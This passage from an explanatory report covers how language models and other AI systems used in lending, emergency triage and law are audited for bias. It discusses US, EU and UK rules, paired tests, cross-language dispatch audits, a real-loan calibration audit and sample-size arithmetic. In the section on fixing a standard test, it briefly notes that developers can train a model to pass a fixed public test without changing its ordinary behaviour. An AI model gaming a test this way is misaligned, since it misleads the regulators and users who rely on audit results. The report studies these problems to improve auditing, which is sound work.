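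Outside auditors are also losing a source of data. On May 1, 2026, the CFPB cut back what lenders must report about small-business loans. It dropped prices, denial reasons and the more detailed racial categories, saying that collecting them was costly and could reduce lending. Researchers built the main mortgage audits from public records of this kind. Auditors would now have much less data for comparing a model's reasons for denying business loans with those of real lenders.

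Mortgage lenders face separate requirements from Freddie Mac and Fannie Mae, which buy many of their loans and issued mandatory AI governance frameworks in December 2025 and April 2026. According to *Hidden in the Reasons*, lenders must document and oversee their AI systems, but practical methods for auditing bias in them remain limited. Many lenders also didn't build the systems they must oversee. The paper cites figures showing that 38% of lenders used AI in 2024 and that 63% of those relied on other companies' products.

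In guidance on model risk first issued in 2011, US bank regulators asked banks to have independent staff check that a model worked as intended. The guidance was mainly meant to keep banks from losing money or making poor decisions because a model was wrong. A model could predict defaults accurately, pass that check and still treat two identical applicants differently.

In the UK, the Financial Conduct Authority relies on its existing rules to regulate AI, mainly the Consumer Duty of 2023. The duty requires firms to monitor whether some groups of customers get worse results than others. This monitoring can reveal disparate impact on real customers, but the duty doesn't prescribe a test of the model.

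### Law: the lawyer is responsible

Rules for lawyers mostly regulate the person who uses the model. In Formal Opinion 512, from July 2024, the American Bar Association applied its existing ethics rules to generative AI. The opinion covers competence, confidentiality, communication with clients, honesty towards courts, supervision and fees. In it, the association doesn't ask lawyers to test a model for bias. The opinion is also only advisory, since each state sets its own binding rules.

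A lawyer who follows this advice will check a draft for invented cases and wrong facts, but this is unlikely to reveal bias between clients. In the hypothetical example of the two tenants, the fault in the letter that claimed only $1,500 was that it asked for less than the other tenant's letter. It contained no false statements, and the lawyer would see only one of the two letters.

Courts have begun to write their own policies. A statewide rule California adopted in 2025 requires any court that allows generative AI to have a policy on it. The policy must prohibit uses that unlawfully discriminate against or have a disparate impact on protected groups, and staff and judges must take reasonable steps to remove biased content from what they produce. The rule is more specific about bias than the Bar Association's opinion, but it also relies on a reader to notice bias in a single document.

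Colorado's 2024 AI law, as first passed, would have covered lending, health care and legal services. It would have required organisations to assess a system's impact every year and take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Legislators postponed it in 2025, so the 2024 text shows what a state might require but is not a guide to current law.

### The EU AI Act: which uses count?

The AI Act places most of its duties on the companies that develop a system (providers) and fewer on the organisations that use it (deployers). The strictest duties apply to "high-risk" uses. The list in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III* includes evaluating people's creditworthiness, triaging emergency patients, and helping a judicial authority research facts and law or apply the law to a case.

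The boundaries leave out much of what auditors have tested. The table combines that list with examples from the European Commission's *Essential Services*:

| Use | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| Scoring a person for a consumer loan or mortgage | Yes |
| Handling complaints about a loan decision | No, unless the system also assesses creditworthiness |
| Valuing the property that secures a loan | No |
| Giving customers tailored information or judging whether a product suits them | No, unless this feeds into a credit assessment |
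| Prioritising patients in an emergency department without assessing them clinically | Yes |
| Transcribing an emergency call | No |
| Summarising medical reports for an official who decides on health benefits | On the list, but exempt if the official must review the reports |
| Helping a judge apply the law to a case | Yes |
| Drafting a letter for a lawyer or advising someone without one | Not on the list |

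A system that assesses patients clinically is more likely to be a medical device, which the Act treats separately. The credit entry covers only natural persons, so it excludes systems that score companies. The asylum entry covers tools that help the authorities examine an application, but not tools that help the applicant write one.

The exemption for summaries is questionable because a summary can keep a stigmatising label and leave out its context. The Commission treats summarising as a narrow procedural task because the official has to check the relevant information before deciding. An official who rereads every report could correct for the missing context, but then the summary would save very little time. More generally, *High-risk AI systems*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, explains that a listed system can be exempt from the high-risk category if it doesn't significantly affect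 the outcome of a decision. A provider that relies on this exemption must document its reasoning, and national authorities can ask to see it.

These boundaries could still move. The European Commission published draft guidelines on them on May 19, 2026. The guidelines aren't strictly binding but will influence regulators, according to Simon, Ridgway and colleagues in *AI Act Update* (2026). Only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation, according to the Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026). The Commission promised final guidelines by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, and plans separate ones on how to meet the high-risk requirements.

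### What will providers have to test?

The Act's most direct duty on bias concerns data. Under *Article 10* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), providers of high-risk systems must examine their training, validation and testing data for biases that are likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. They must also take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and reduce those biases.

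This duty suits a company that trains a credit-scoring model on its own loan records. It is harder to apply to a company that writes a prompt for somebody else's language model, since that company usually can't see the training data. For systems developed without training a model, the duty covers only the testing data. A careful provider could meet it by building a varied set of test cases, but good test cases don't by themselves show whether the model treats people equally.

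The Act also requires providers to test high-risk systems against metrics and thresholds set in advance. Of the laws discussed here, this comes closest to requiring a bias test, since the risks providers must consider include discrimination. But providers choose the metrics and thresholds themselves, so two triage tools could each pass a different test, and a hospital would learn little by comparing the results.

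The EU's AI Act requires some deployers, including banks that score borrowers, to assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before they first use it. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, requires the EU's AI Office to produce a template questionnaire for this assessment, and a bank can fill it in without running the model.

The same amendment makes some tests easier. EU law tightly restricts the use of sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health. The original Act already let providers of high-risk systems use such data to find and correct bias, and the amendment extends this permission to deployers and to other AI systems. The permission explicitly creates no obligation for them to look for bias. In January 2026, the EU's data protection bodies asked that such uses still be allowed only when strictly necessary, as National Law Review reports, and the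 final text includes that limit.

One condition of this permission is that synthetic or anonymised data would not be good enough. A paired test can use invented cases, so it rarely needs anyone's real ethnicity. The permission matters most for finding disparate impact, because the auditor needs to know which groups the real applicants belong to.

None of the high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for the uses on the list. After the amendment, the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* lists start dates of December 2, 2027 for those uses and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. One reason the EU gave for the delay was that the technical standards were late. A provider that follows those standards will be presumed to comply with the Act, so they may supply the method that the law leaves out. The international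 standards bodies ISO and IEC already have documents on bias, including a 2024 specification on treating unwanted bias. But it covers classification and regression, which means sorting cases into categories and predicting numbers, so it offers little help with a letter or a medical summary.

### Guidance that names a method

The most specific instructions come from British government guidance. *AI Insights*, last updated in March 2026, sorts uses of language models into four risk levels. Loan approvals and medical triage start at "high", where the guidance calls for counterfactual tests, tests of combined traits such as race and sex, and continuous monitoring. Open-ended output raises the risk one level, so a triage chatbot that answers in its own words would be "critical" and need a monthly external audit.

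Even this guidance sets no pass mark and instead advises each organisation to set its own thresholds, record its reasons and block any release that exceeds them. It also doesn't specify how many cases to use, how many names to use per group, or how to allow for answers that vary when the prompt stays the same. An organisation could therefore follow the guidance by testing 20 pairs and report that it found no bias.

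| Sector and instrument | Whom it binds | Does it require a bias test? | Method or threshold | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **US health:** 45 CFR 92.210 | Federally funded health organisations, HHS programmes and insurance exchanges | No, but it requires reasonable efforts to identify tools and reduce risk | Neither | In the federal code as of July 2026 |
| **US credit:** ECOA and Regulation B | Lenders | No, but it protects some voluntary tests | Neither | Amended rule in force since July 21, 2026, with two lawsuits pending |
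| **US law:** ABA Formal Opinion 512 | Nobody directly, as it is advice on lawyers' ethics rules | No | Neither | Issued in July 2024 |
| **EU, all three sectors:** AI Act, high-risk uses | Mainly providers | Yes, in general terms | The provider chooses both | Applies from December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028 for regulated products |
| **UK, all sectors:** *AI Insights* | Nobody, as it is guidance | It calls for one in high-risk uses | Names counterfactual tests, but leaves thresholds to the organisation | Updated in March 2026 |

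### Should a rule fix the test?

There is a good case for requiring a standard test method. An organisation that can choose its own test can choose one its model will pass. It could show the model side-by-side applications that are identical except for the names, which every model in one study ranked as ties. Or it could use so few cases that no result would be statistically significant. A standard method would prevent this and let a hospital compare two products. It would also make the rule easier to enforce, because a regulator can check whether a company ran a required test much more easily than whether its efforts were reasonable.

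Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that use automated hiring tools to get an independent bias audit every year. The auditor must divide each group's selection rate by that of the most-selected group. The city sets no pass mark, but US employment guidelines have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign.

The same calculation would not have flagged the best-known result in lending. In the 2024 mortgage audit, GPT-4 Turbo approved 96% of the white applicants and 87% of the Black applicants, a ratio of 0.91, which is above the 0.8 threshold. But it denied about 4% of the white applicants and 13% of the Black applicants, so Black applicants were about three times as likely to be turned down. The ratio also leaves out the higher interest rates the model suggested for the Black applicants it approved.

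A limit on the flip rate could do even worse. In Young and Matthews's emergency triage audit, switching the patient's gender changed 12.0% of DeepSeek V3.1's answers and 12.7% of Mistral Small 3.2's. With a limit of 12.5%, DeepSeek would have passed despite having the largest net gap against women, and Mistral would have failed despite a gap indistinguishable from zero.

Developers can also train a model to pass a fixed, public test without changing how it treats people in ordinary use. And a model's response to one cue doesn't reliably predict its response to another. The 19 models in Törnberg's study slightly favoured Black names but heavily penalised African American English, so all of them would have passed if a rule had required only a name test.

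A rule can also keep a mistaken remedy in use, because it may take years to change after a new study contradicts the remedy. *AI Insights* lists step-by-step reasoning as a remedy for high-risk uses, but in the triage audit, a similar instruction widened DeepSeek's net gap against women.

A better option would be for regulators to require every audit to report which cues it used, how often the model changed its answer when the same prompt was repeated, the smallest gap the test could have detected, and the exact configuration of the model. A company could still choose a weak test, but the weakness would be visible, and the regulator could reject a finding of "no bias" from 20 pairs without having to prescribe a better design. The configuration matters because the copy of a model that a vendor tests may behave differently from the one a hospital runs, as the two copies of Gemma did in the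 pain audit.

Reporting rules would still not settle how large a gap is too large. Statistics can show that a triage model makes women's ratings less urgent by 4 percentage points, but not whether a hospital should be allowed to use it, especially if the nurses it would assist also have a gap in their ratings. Current rules mostly leave that decision to the company that sells the model or the organisation that uses it.

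## Who and what is untested, and how could a live system be audited?

Most medical studies of language models don't test for bias, and those that do mostly look at sex, race and age. No published audit seems to have examined a language model's decisions about real patients, borrowers or litigants. An audit of a conventional lending model shows how such decisions could be audited, but the method needs data that outsiders rarely get and more people than a small hospital or lender sees in a year.

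### How many studies test for bias?

Gupta, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Evaluation in Medical Applications of Large Language Models*, counted medical studies published up to June 2025. Of these, 278 (about 27%) assessed bias in some way, and 757 evaluated a medical use of a language model without assessing bias. They report lower rates of bias assessment in psychiatry (11.7%), oncology (9.8%) and radiology (6.5%). The low rate in psychiatry matters because some of the largest differences in the medical audits were in mental health recommendations.

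Pediatrics and automated grading have even less coverage. *Large Language Models Using Clinical Text in Pediatrics* reviewed 40 studies and found one that compared fairness across groups of patients. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) covers 49 studies in which a language model graded medical text, and only three formally assessed fairness. The lack of testing for graders is a problem for audits of letters or summaries, because a second model is the cheapest way to grade thousands of them. If that model unfairly gives higher scores to letters written for one group, the audit will measure its bias as well as that of the model being audited.

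*Bias in Large AI Models for Medicine and Healthcare* (2025) reports that the number of studies on the subject rose from 15 in 2023 to 55 by June 2025, and Young and Matthews cite a 2026 review by Xiao and colleagues that covers 92. These totals are smaller than Gupta and colleagues' total because they count only studies about bias, not every study that checked for it. The 2025 survey lists tests in real use and repeated tests over time among the main gaps.

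### Age, disability, migration and combined traits

Race is the easiest trait to audit because an auditor can usually change a person's stated race or name without changing the rest of the case. Other traits get less attention, partly because they are harder to change on their own.

Auditors often hold age fixed. In *Beyond Accuracy*, the line stating the patient's race and sex always gave the age as 45, even when the case described someone older or younger. Young and Matthews gave each of their own pain cases a single age. Yet age can change what an audit finds about sex, as it did for Gemini 3 Flash in emergency triage. *Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning* (2026) found that models almost always assigned certain cases to women, a pattern that women's higher rates of depression and anxiety (1.5 to 2 times those of men) can't explain. It also left out age and ethnicity,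 so it couldn't show whether ethnicity made any difference.

Disability is even harder to audit because it often changes the right answer. Slurred speech is a warning sign of a stroke, but it may be normal for a patient with cerebral palsy. An auditor who adds cerebral palsy to a case has changed the medical evidence as well as the patient's group. Lending audits should be simpler, since using a wheelchair doesn't indicate whether someone will repay, but none of the main mortgage audits compared applicants with and without a disability.

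The evidence on migrants is fragmentary. The Warsaw theft study varied the defendant's birthplace, and the bank statement test varied the names of people who had sent the applicant money. Neither varied immigration status or a patient's need for an interpreter.

Testing for bias across combinations of traits requires many more comparisons than testing each trait separately. Four racial groups, two sexes, three age bands and a yes-or-no disability make 48 groups, which gives 1,128 possible pairs of groups to compare. An auditor who invents cases can easily fill every group, but correcting for so many comparisons makes real differences harder to detect. In real records, many of the groups will contain very few cases.

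### The same emergency call in English and Mandarin

Audits in Polish, Korean and Chinese each used one language, so they can't show whether a model treats people differently when the language changes. *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch*, from May 2026, compared English and Mandarin. William Guey and colleagues wrote 15 emergency calls in English, and an interpreter produced Mandarin versions with Chinese street names and institutions.

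Each call came in two versions. In the calls about religion, one version mentioned Islamic dress or a Muslim name and the other didn't. In those about race, one version described the suspect as a Black man and the other gave no race. The calls about gender made the same person female in one version and male in the other. Eleven models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, rated every version 30 times in each language, from 1 (no police needed) to 5 (an immediate specialised response). The table shows the average difference between the two versions, ignoring its direction:

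| Detail that changed | English | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| Religious appearance | 0.210 | 0.176 |
| Gender | 0.079 | 0.154 |
| Race | 0.109 | 0.055 |

The gender difference was about twice as large in Mandarin as in English, and the reverse was true of the racial difference, so an audit in only one of the languages would have missed about half of one difference.

The results mostly don't support the researchers' conclusion that bias reverses direction between languages. Averaged over the models, the difference had the same direction in both languages for nine of the 15 calls, had opposite directions for three, and was zero for the other three. The language mainly changed the size of the difference.

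The direction depended more on the situation. Signs that a man was Muslim raised the priority of a call about a bag he had left in the subway, by 0.39 in English and 0.23 in Mandarin. They lowered the priority of a call about a man loitering near a monument, by 0.23 in English and 0.26 in Mandarin, mostly because of a few models. When a caller reported being followed home at night, describing the follower as Black lowered the priority by 0.22 in English. The lower priority could spare an innocent man an encounter with armed police or leave a frightened caller waiting. The audit had no correct answers to compare with, so it can't show which rating was better.

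Nearly all the differences came from nine ambiguous calls, where the average difference was 0.21. In the other six, which described violence in progress, such as a stabbing, it was 0.015. In the dizziness audit, gaps were also larger when the diagnosis was unclear.

With only five calls per category, one call can dominate an average. In a call about stolen underwear, for example, the gender difference was 11 times as large in Mandarin as in English. The Mandarin calls also took place in China, so the setting changed along with the language. The figures are therefore weak evidence about Mandarin in general and no direct evidence about medicine, lending or law. They are still a good reason to repeat an audit in each language a system's users speak.

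### Has anyone audited a language model in use?

A search of papers posted to a large preprint archive since December 2025 found no bias audit of a language model in use at a hospital, lender, court or law firm. Such audits may exist in medical journals or in companies' private files. The test of ChatGPT Health comes closest, because the researchers used the live product, though with invented patients.

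Even for older kinds of machine learning, organisations typically audit a system once, at launch, and rarely monitor it afterwards, according to *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026). If a lender later retrains its model or starts serving a different region, the gap between groups can widen while overall accuracy stays the same, and this will go unnoticed unless someone measures the gap.

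An outsider can audit a live system by sending it test cases, without seeing how the model works. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) describes a version in which whoever commissions the audit sets the largest acceptable gap between groups. Such an audit needs very little cooperation, but the test cases may not resemble those that real users bring.

An auditor could instead examine decisions the system has already made about real people, and what happened to those people. Jarrett and colleagues judged models' triage choices against real outcomes, but the models had played no part in those patients' care. The best example of auditing a system that did make the decisions comes from lending.

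### An audit of 79,251 real loans

In *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) audited a large US online lending platform that approved and priced loans with no human involved. The platform used a machine-learning model, not a language model, to estimate risk from a set of variables about the applicant. Two of the researchers, Julian Nyarko and Sharad Goel, had also worked on the early name and hiring audits.

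Coots and colleagues had the repayment history of 79,251 three-year personal loans made in 2019, and every variable that the platform's model had used. They could therefore check whether a gap in interest rates came from bias or from a difference in risk. Outsiders usually can't tell, because the lender may use risk factors that they don't see.

They first compared profits across groups. If a lender prices each loan to match its risk, loans to every group should earn about the same return. If one group's loans earn more, that group has probably paid too much for its risk. Loans to White, Hispanic and Asian borrowers earned between 8.3% and 8.8% a year, compared with 7.7% for Black borrowers. Loans to women earned 9.1%, compared with 8.3% for men. Black borrowers and men had therefore received favourable prices relative to their actual risk.

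Comparing default rates would have been simpler but can mislead. Suppose a lender estimates each applicant's risk of default perfectly and accepts everyone whose risk is below 10%. If most applicants in one group have a risk of about 3% and most in another have a risk of about 7%, the second group will default more than twice as often, even though the lender applied the same rule to everyone.

The researchers then looked for the cause in the risk estimates. A risk model is calibrated if its predictions match what happens. If it predicts a 10% chance of default for each of 1,000 people, about 100 should default. If only 80 out of 1,000 women with that prediction default, the model overestimates women's risk and the lender charges them too much.

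The platform withheld its risk scores, so the researchers trained a substitute model on the same variables, without race or sex. The substitute underestimated the risk of Black borrowers and slightly overestimated that of women. It predicted default only moderately well, rating a borrower who defaulted as riskier than one who didn't about two-thirds of the time. The researchers therefore checked the result against the platform's interest rates, which should rise with its risk estimates. Among borrowers with the same interest rate, Black borrowers defaulted more often than White borrowers, and women less often than men. This is good evidence that the platform's model made the same errors.

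Coots and colleagues also found evidence against two other explanations. One was that the platform deliberately accepted lower returns from safer groups, but it had set higher targets for Black borrowers and men. The other was that those groups were better at shopping around, but the pattern remained when the researchers simulated everyone accepting a first offer. The pandemic could also explain the pattern, since it struck while borrowers were repaying these loans and may have affected some groups more than others, which no lender could have predicted in 2019.

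Including race and sex in the substitute model corrected its calibration, but US law forbids lenders to use them. The change would have cut approvals of Black applicants by 3 percentage points and raised their average interest rate by 0.8 points. Whether the existing prices help Black borrowers is debatable, because a cheap loan is a mixed benefit to someone who can't repay it.

A counterfactual audit would have missed these errors. The platform's model never received the applicant's race or sex, so changing them could not have changed a price.

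### Applying the method to a language model

The same check would work for a language model that assigns triage levels. At each level, the auditor would compare how often patients from each group turned out to need urgent care. But this check would have missed DeepSeek's bias in EQUITRIAGE, so an auditor needs paired tests as well.

A model that writes letters or summaries makes no prediction to check. The auditor would have to link each document to a later event, such as whether a tenant got a deposit back, but many other things also affect that event.

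US lenders aren't allowed to ask for an applicant's race except for mortgages, so the platform used a standard method that estimates it from surname and address. Suppose 40% of people with the applicant's surname are Black and 60% are White, and the applicant's neighbourhood is home to 4 in every 10,000 Black Americans and 1 in every 10,000 White Americans. Multiplying each surname share by the matching neighbourhood figure gives 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 for Black and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for White. The probability that the applicant is Black is then 1.6/(1.6 + 0.6), or about 73%.

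Mistakes in these estimates usually shrink the measured gap. If two equally large groups have true denial rates of 12% and 10%, and the method puts a fifth of each in the wrong group, the measured rates will be 11.6% and 10.4%, and the gap will shrink from 2 percentage points to 1.2. Coots and colleagues cite research suggesting that such estimates can significantly understate racial disparities. The method is useless for disability, because names and addresses hardly reveal it.

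Hospitals often record race, but they can't freely share patient records for privacy reasons. Many researchers say little about how they handle privacy. In the review of 40 studies of children's records, 34 didn't state whether their model complied with the US health privacy law. A hospital can avoid sharing records by running the audit itself and publishing only totals. But totals for very small groups can identify people, so the hospital may have to leave out the groups that most need testing.

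Vendors can also keep their systems secret. Coots and colleagues had unusually good access but never saw the platform's risk scores. An outsider who can only send queries may have to pay for each one. *Audit Me If You Can* (Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that needs fewer queries. It keeps a set of simpler models that fit all the answers so far, works out the smallest and largest gap between groups that those models allow, and chooses the next queries to narrow that range. The researchers tested it on online comments and short biographies, not on medical or loan files. A hospital or bank that buys a system can take the more direct route of demanding access to its scores and logs in the contract.

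A provider can change or withdraw a model after an audit. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Mika Facchini had four models decide in September 2025 whether to invest in start-ups whose founders differed only in name and university. By September 2026, providers had retired two of the models, and a third was no longer available by the same route. The fourth was still offered under the same name, but its pattern of bias had changed significantly. For example, its preference for founders from elite universities had shrunk to about four-fifths of its earlier size.

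The replacement models also favoured those founders, but by different amounts. An old audit may therefore still indicate the direction of a bias, though not its size. Providers promised between zero and six months' notice of changes. Facchini recommends recording the model version with every response and repeating the audit whenever the model changes. A hospital that runs an open model on its own computers can decide when to change the model.

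Some decisions are hard to audit because the outcome needed to check them is missing. Coots and colleagues could audit prices but not approvals, because nobody knows whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. A lender could reject Black applicants at random, offer normal terms to those it accepted, and still pass the profit test. In medicine, treatment can hide what would have happened without it. If a model rates a case urgent and the patient recovers after quick treatment, the rating may look like a false alarm. The hospital may also never find out that a patient got worse after a model helped send them home.

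Both gaps can be narrowed. A hospital could phone a random sample of the patients it sent home. A lender could approve a small random share of the applicants it would normally reject, but it would lose money on some of these loans, and some borrowers would end up with debts they couldn't repay.

### How many people does an audit need?

Suppose a lender's true denial rates are 10% for one group and 12% for another. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level, the auditor needs this many people in each group:

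*n* = (1.960 + 0.842)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.12 × 0.88) / (0.12 − 0.10)² ≈ 3,840

The 1.960 comes from the 5% level and the 0.842 from the 80% chance. The second bracket measures how much the two denial rates vary by luck. Because the gap is squared, halving it would roughly quadruple the number of people needed. If the auditor has to estimate race and misclassifies a fifth of each group, the number rises to about 10,700 per group.

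Real groups are rarely equal in size. If the group with the higher denial rate makes up 10% of applicants, the auditor needs about 2,270 people from that group and 20,400 others, roughly 22,700 in all. A lender with 2,000 applications a year would need more than 11 years to collect them, and its provider would probably have replaced the model several times by then. With one year's applications, the lender could reliably detect only gaps of about 8 points or more, such as 10% against 18%. Detecting a gap would still not show whether the model caused it.

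Rare outcomes make this harder for a small hospital. Suppose 1% of the men sent home with the help of a triage tool get seriously worse, compared with 1.5% of the women. Detecting that difference would require following up with about 7,750 men and 7,750 women who were sent home.

Small organisations can pool their data. Twelve lenders of that size could together collect enough applications in a year, but only if they all used the same configuration. A vendor with many customers is better placed to pool the data than any single customer.

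A small lender can also rerun its old applications through the model with one detail changed. Each application serves as its own comparison, so the auditor needs far fewer applications. If about 8% of decisions change, as in the invented loan audit, roughly 1,600 applications are enough to detect a net gap of 2 percentage points. The applicants can belong to any group. The lender in this example already has that many applications from a single year and could rerun them after every update. Like any paired test, this one would still miss errors such as those in the platform's risk estimates.
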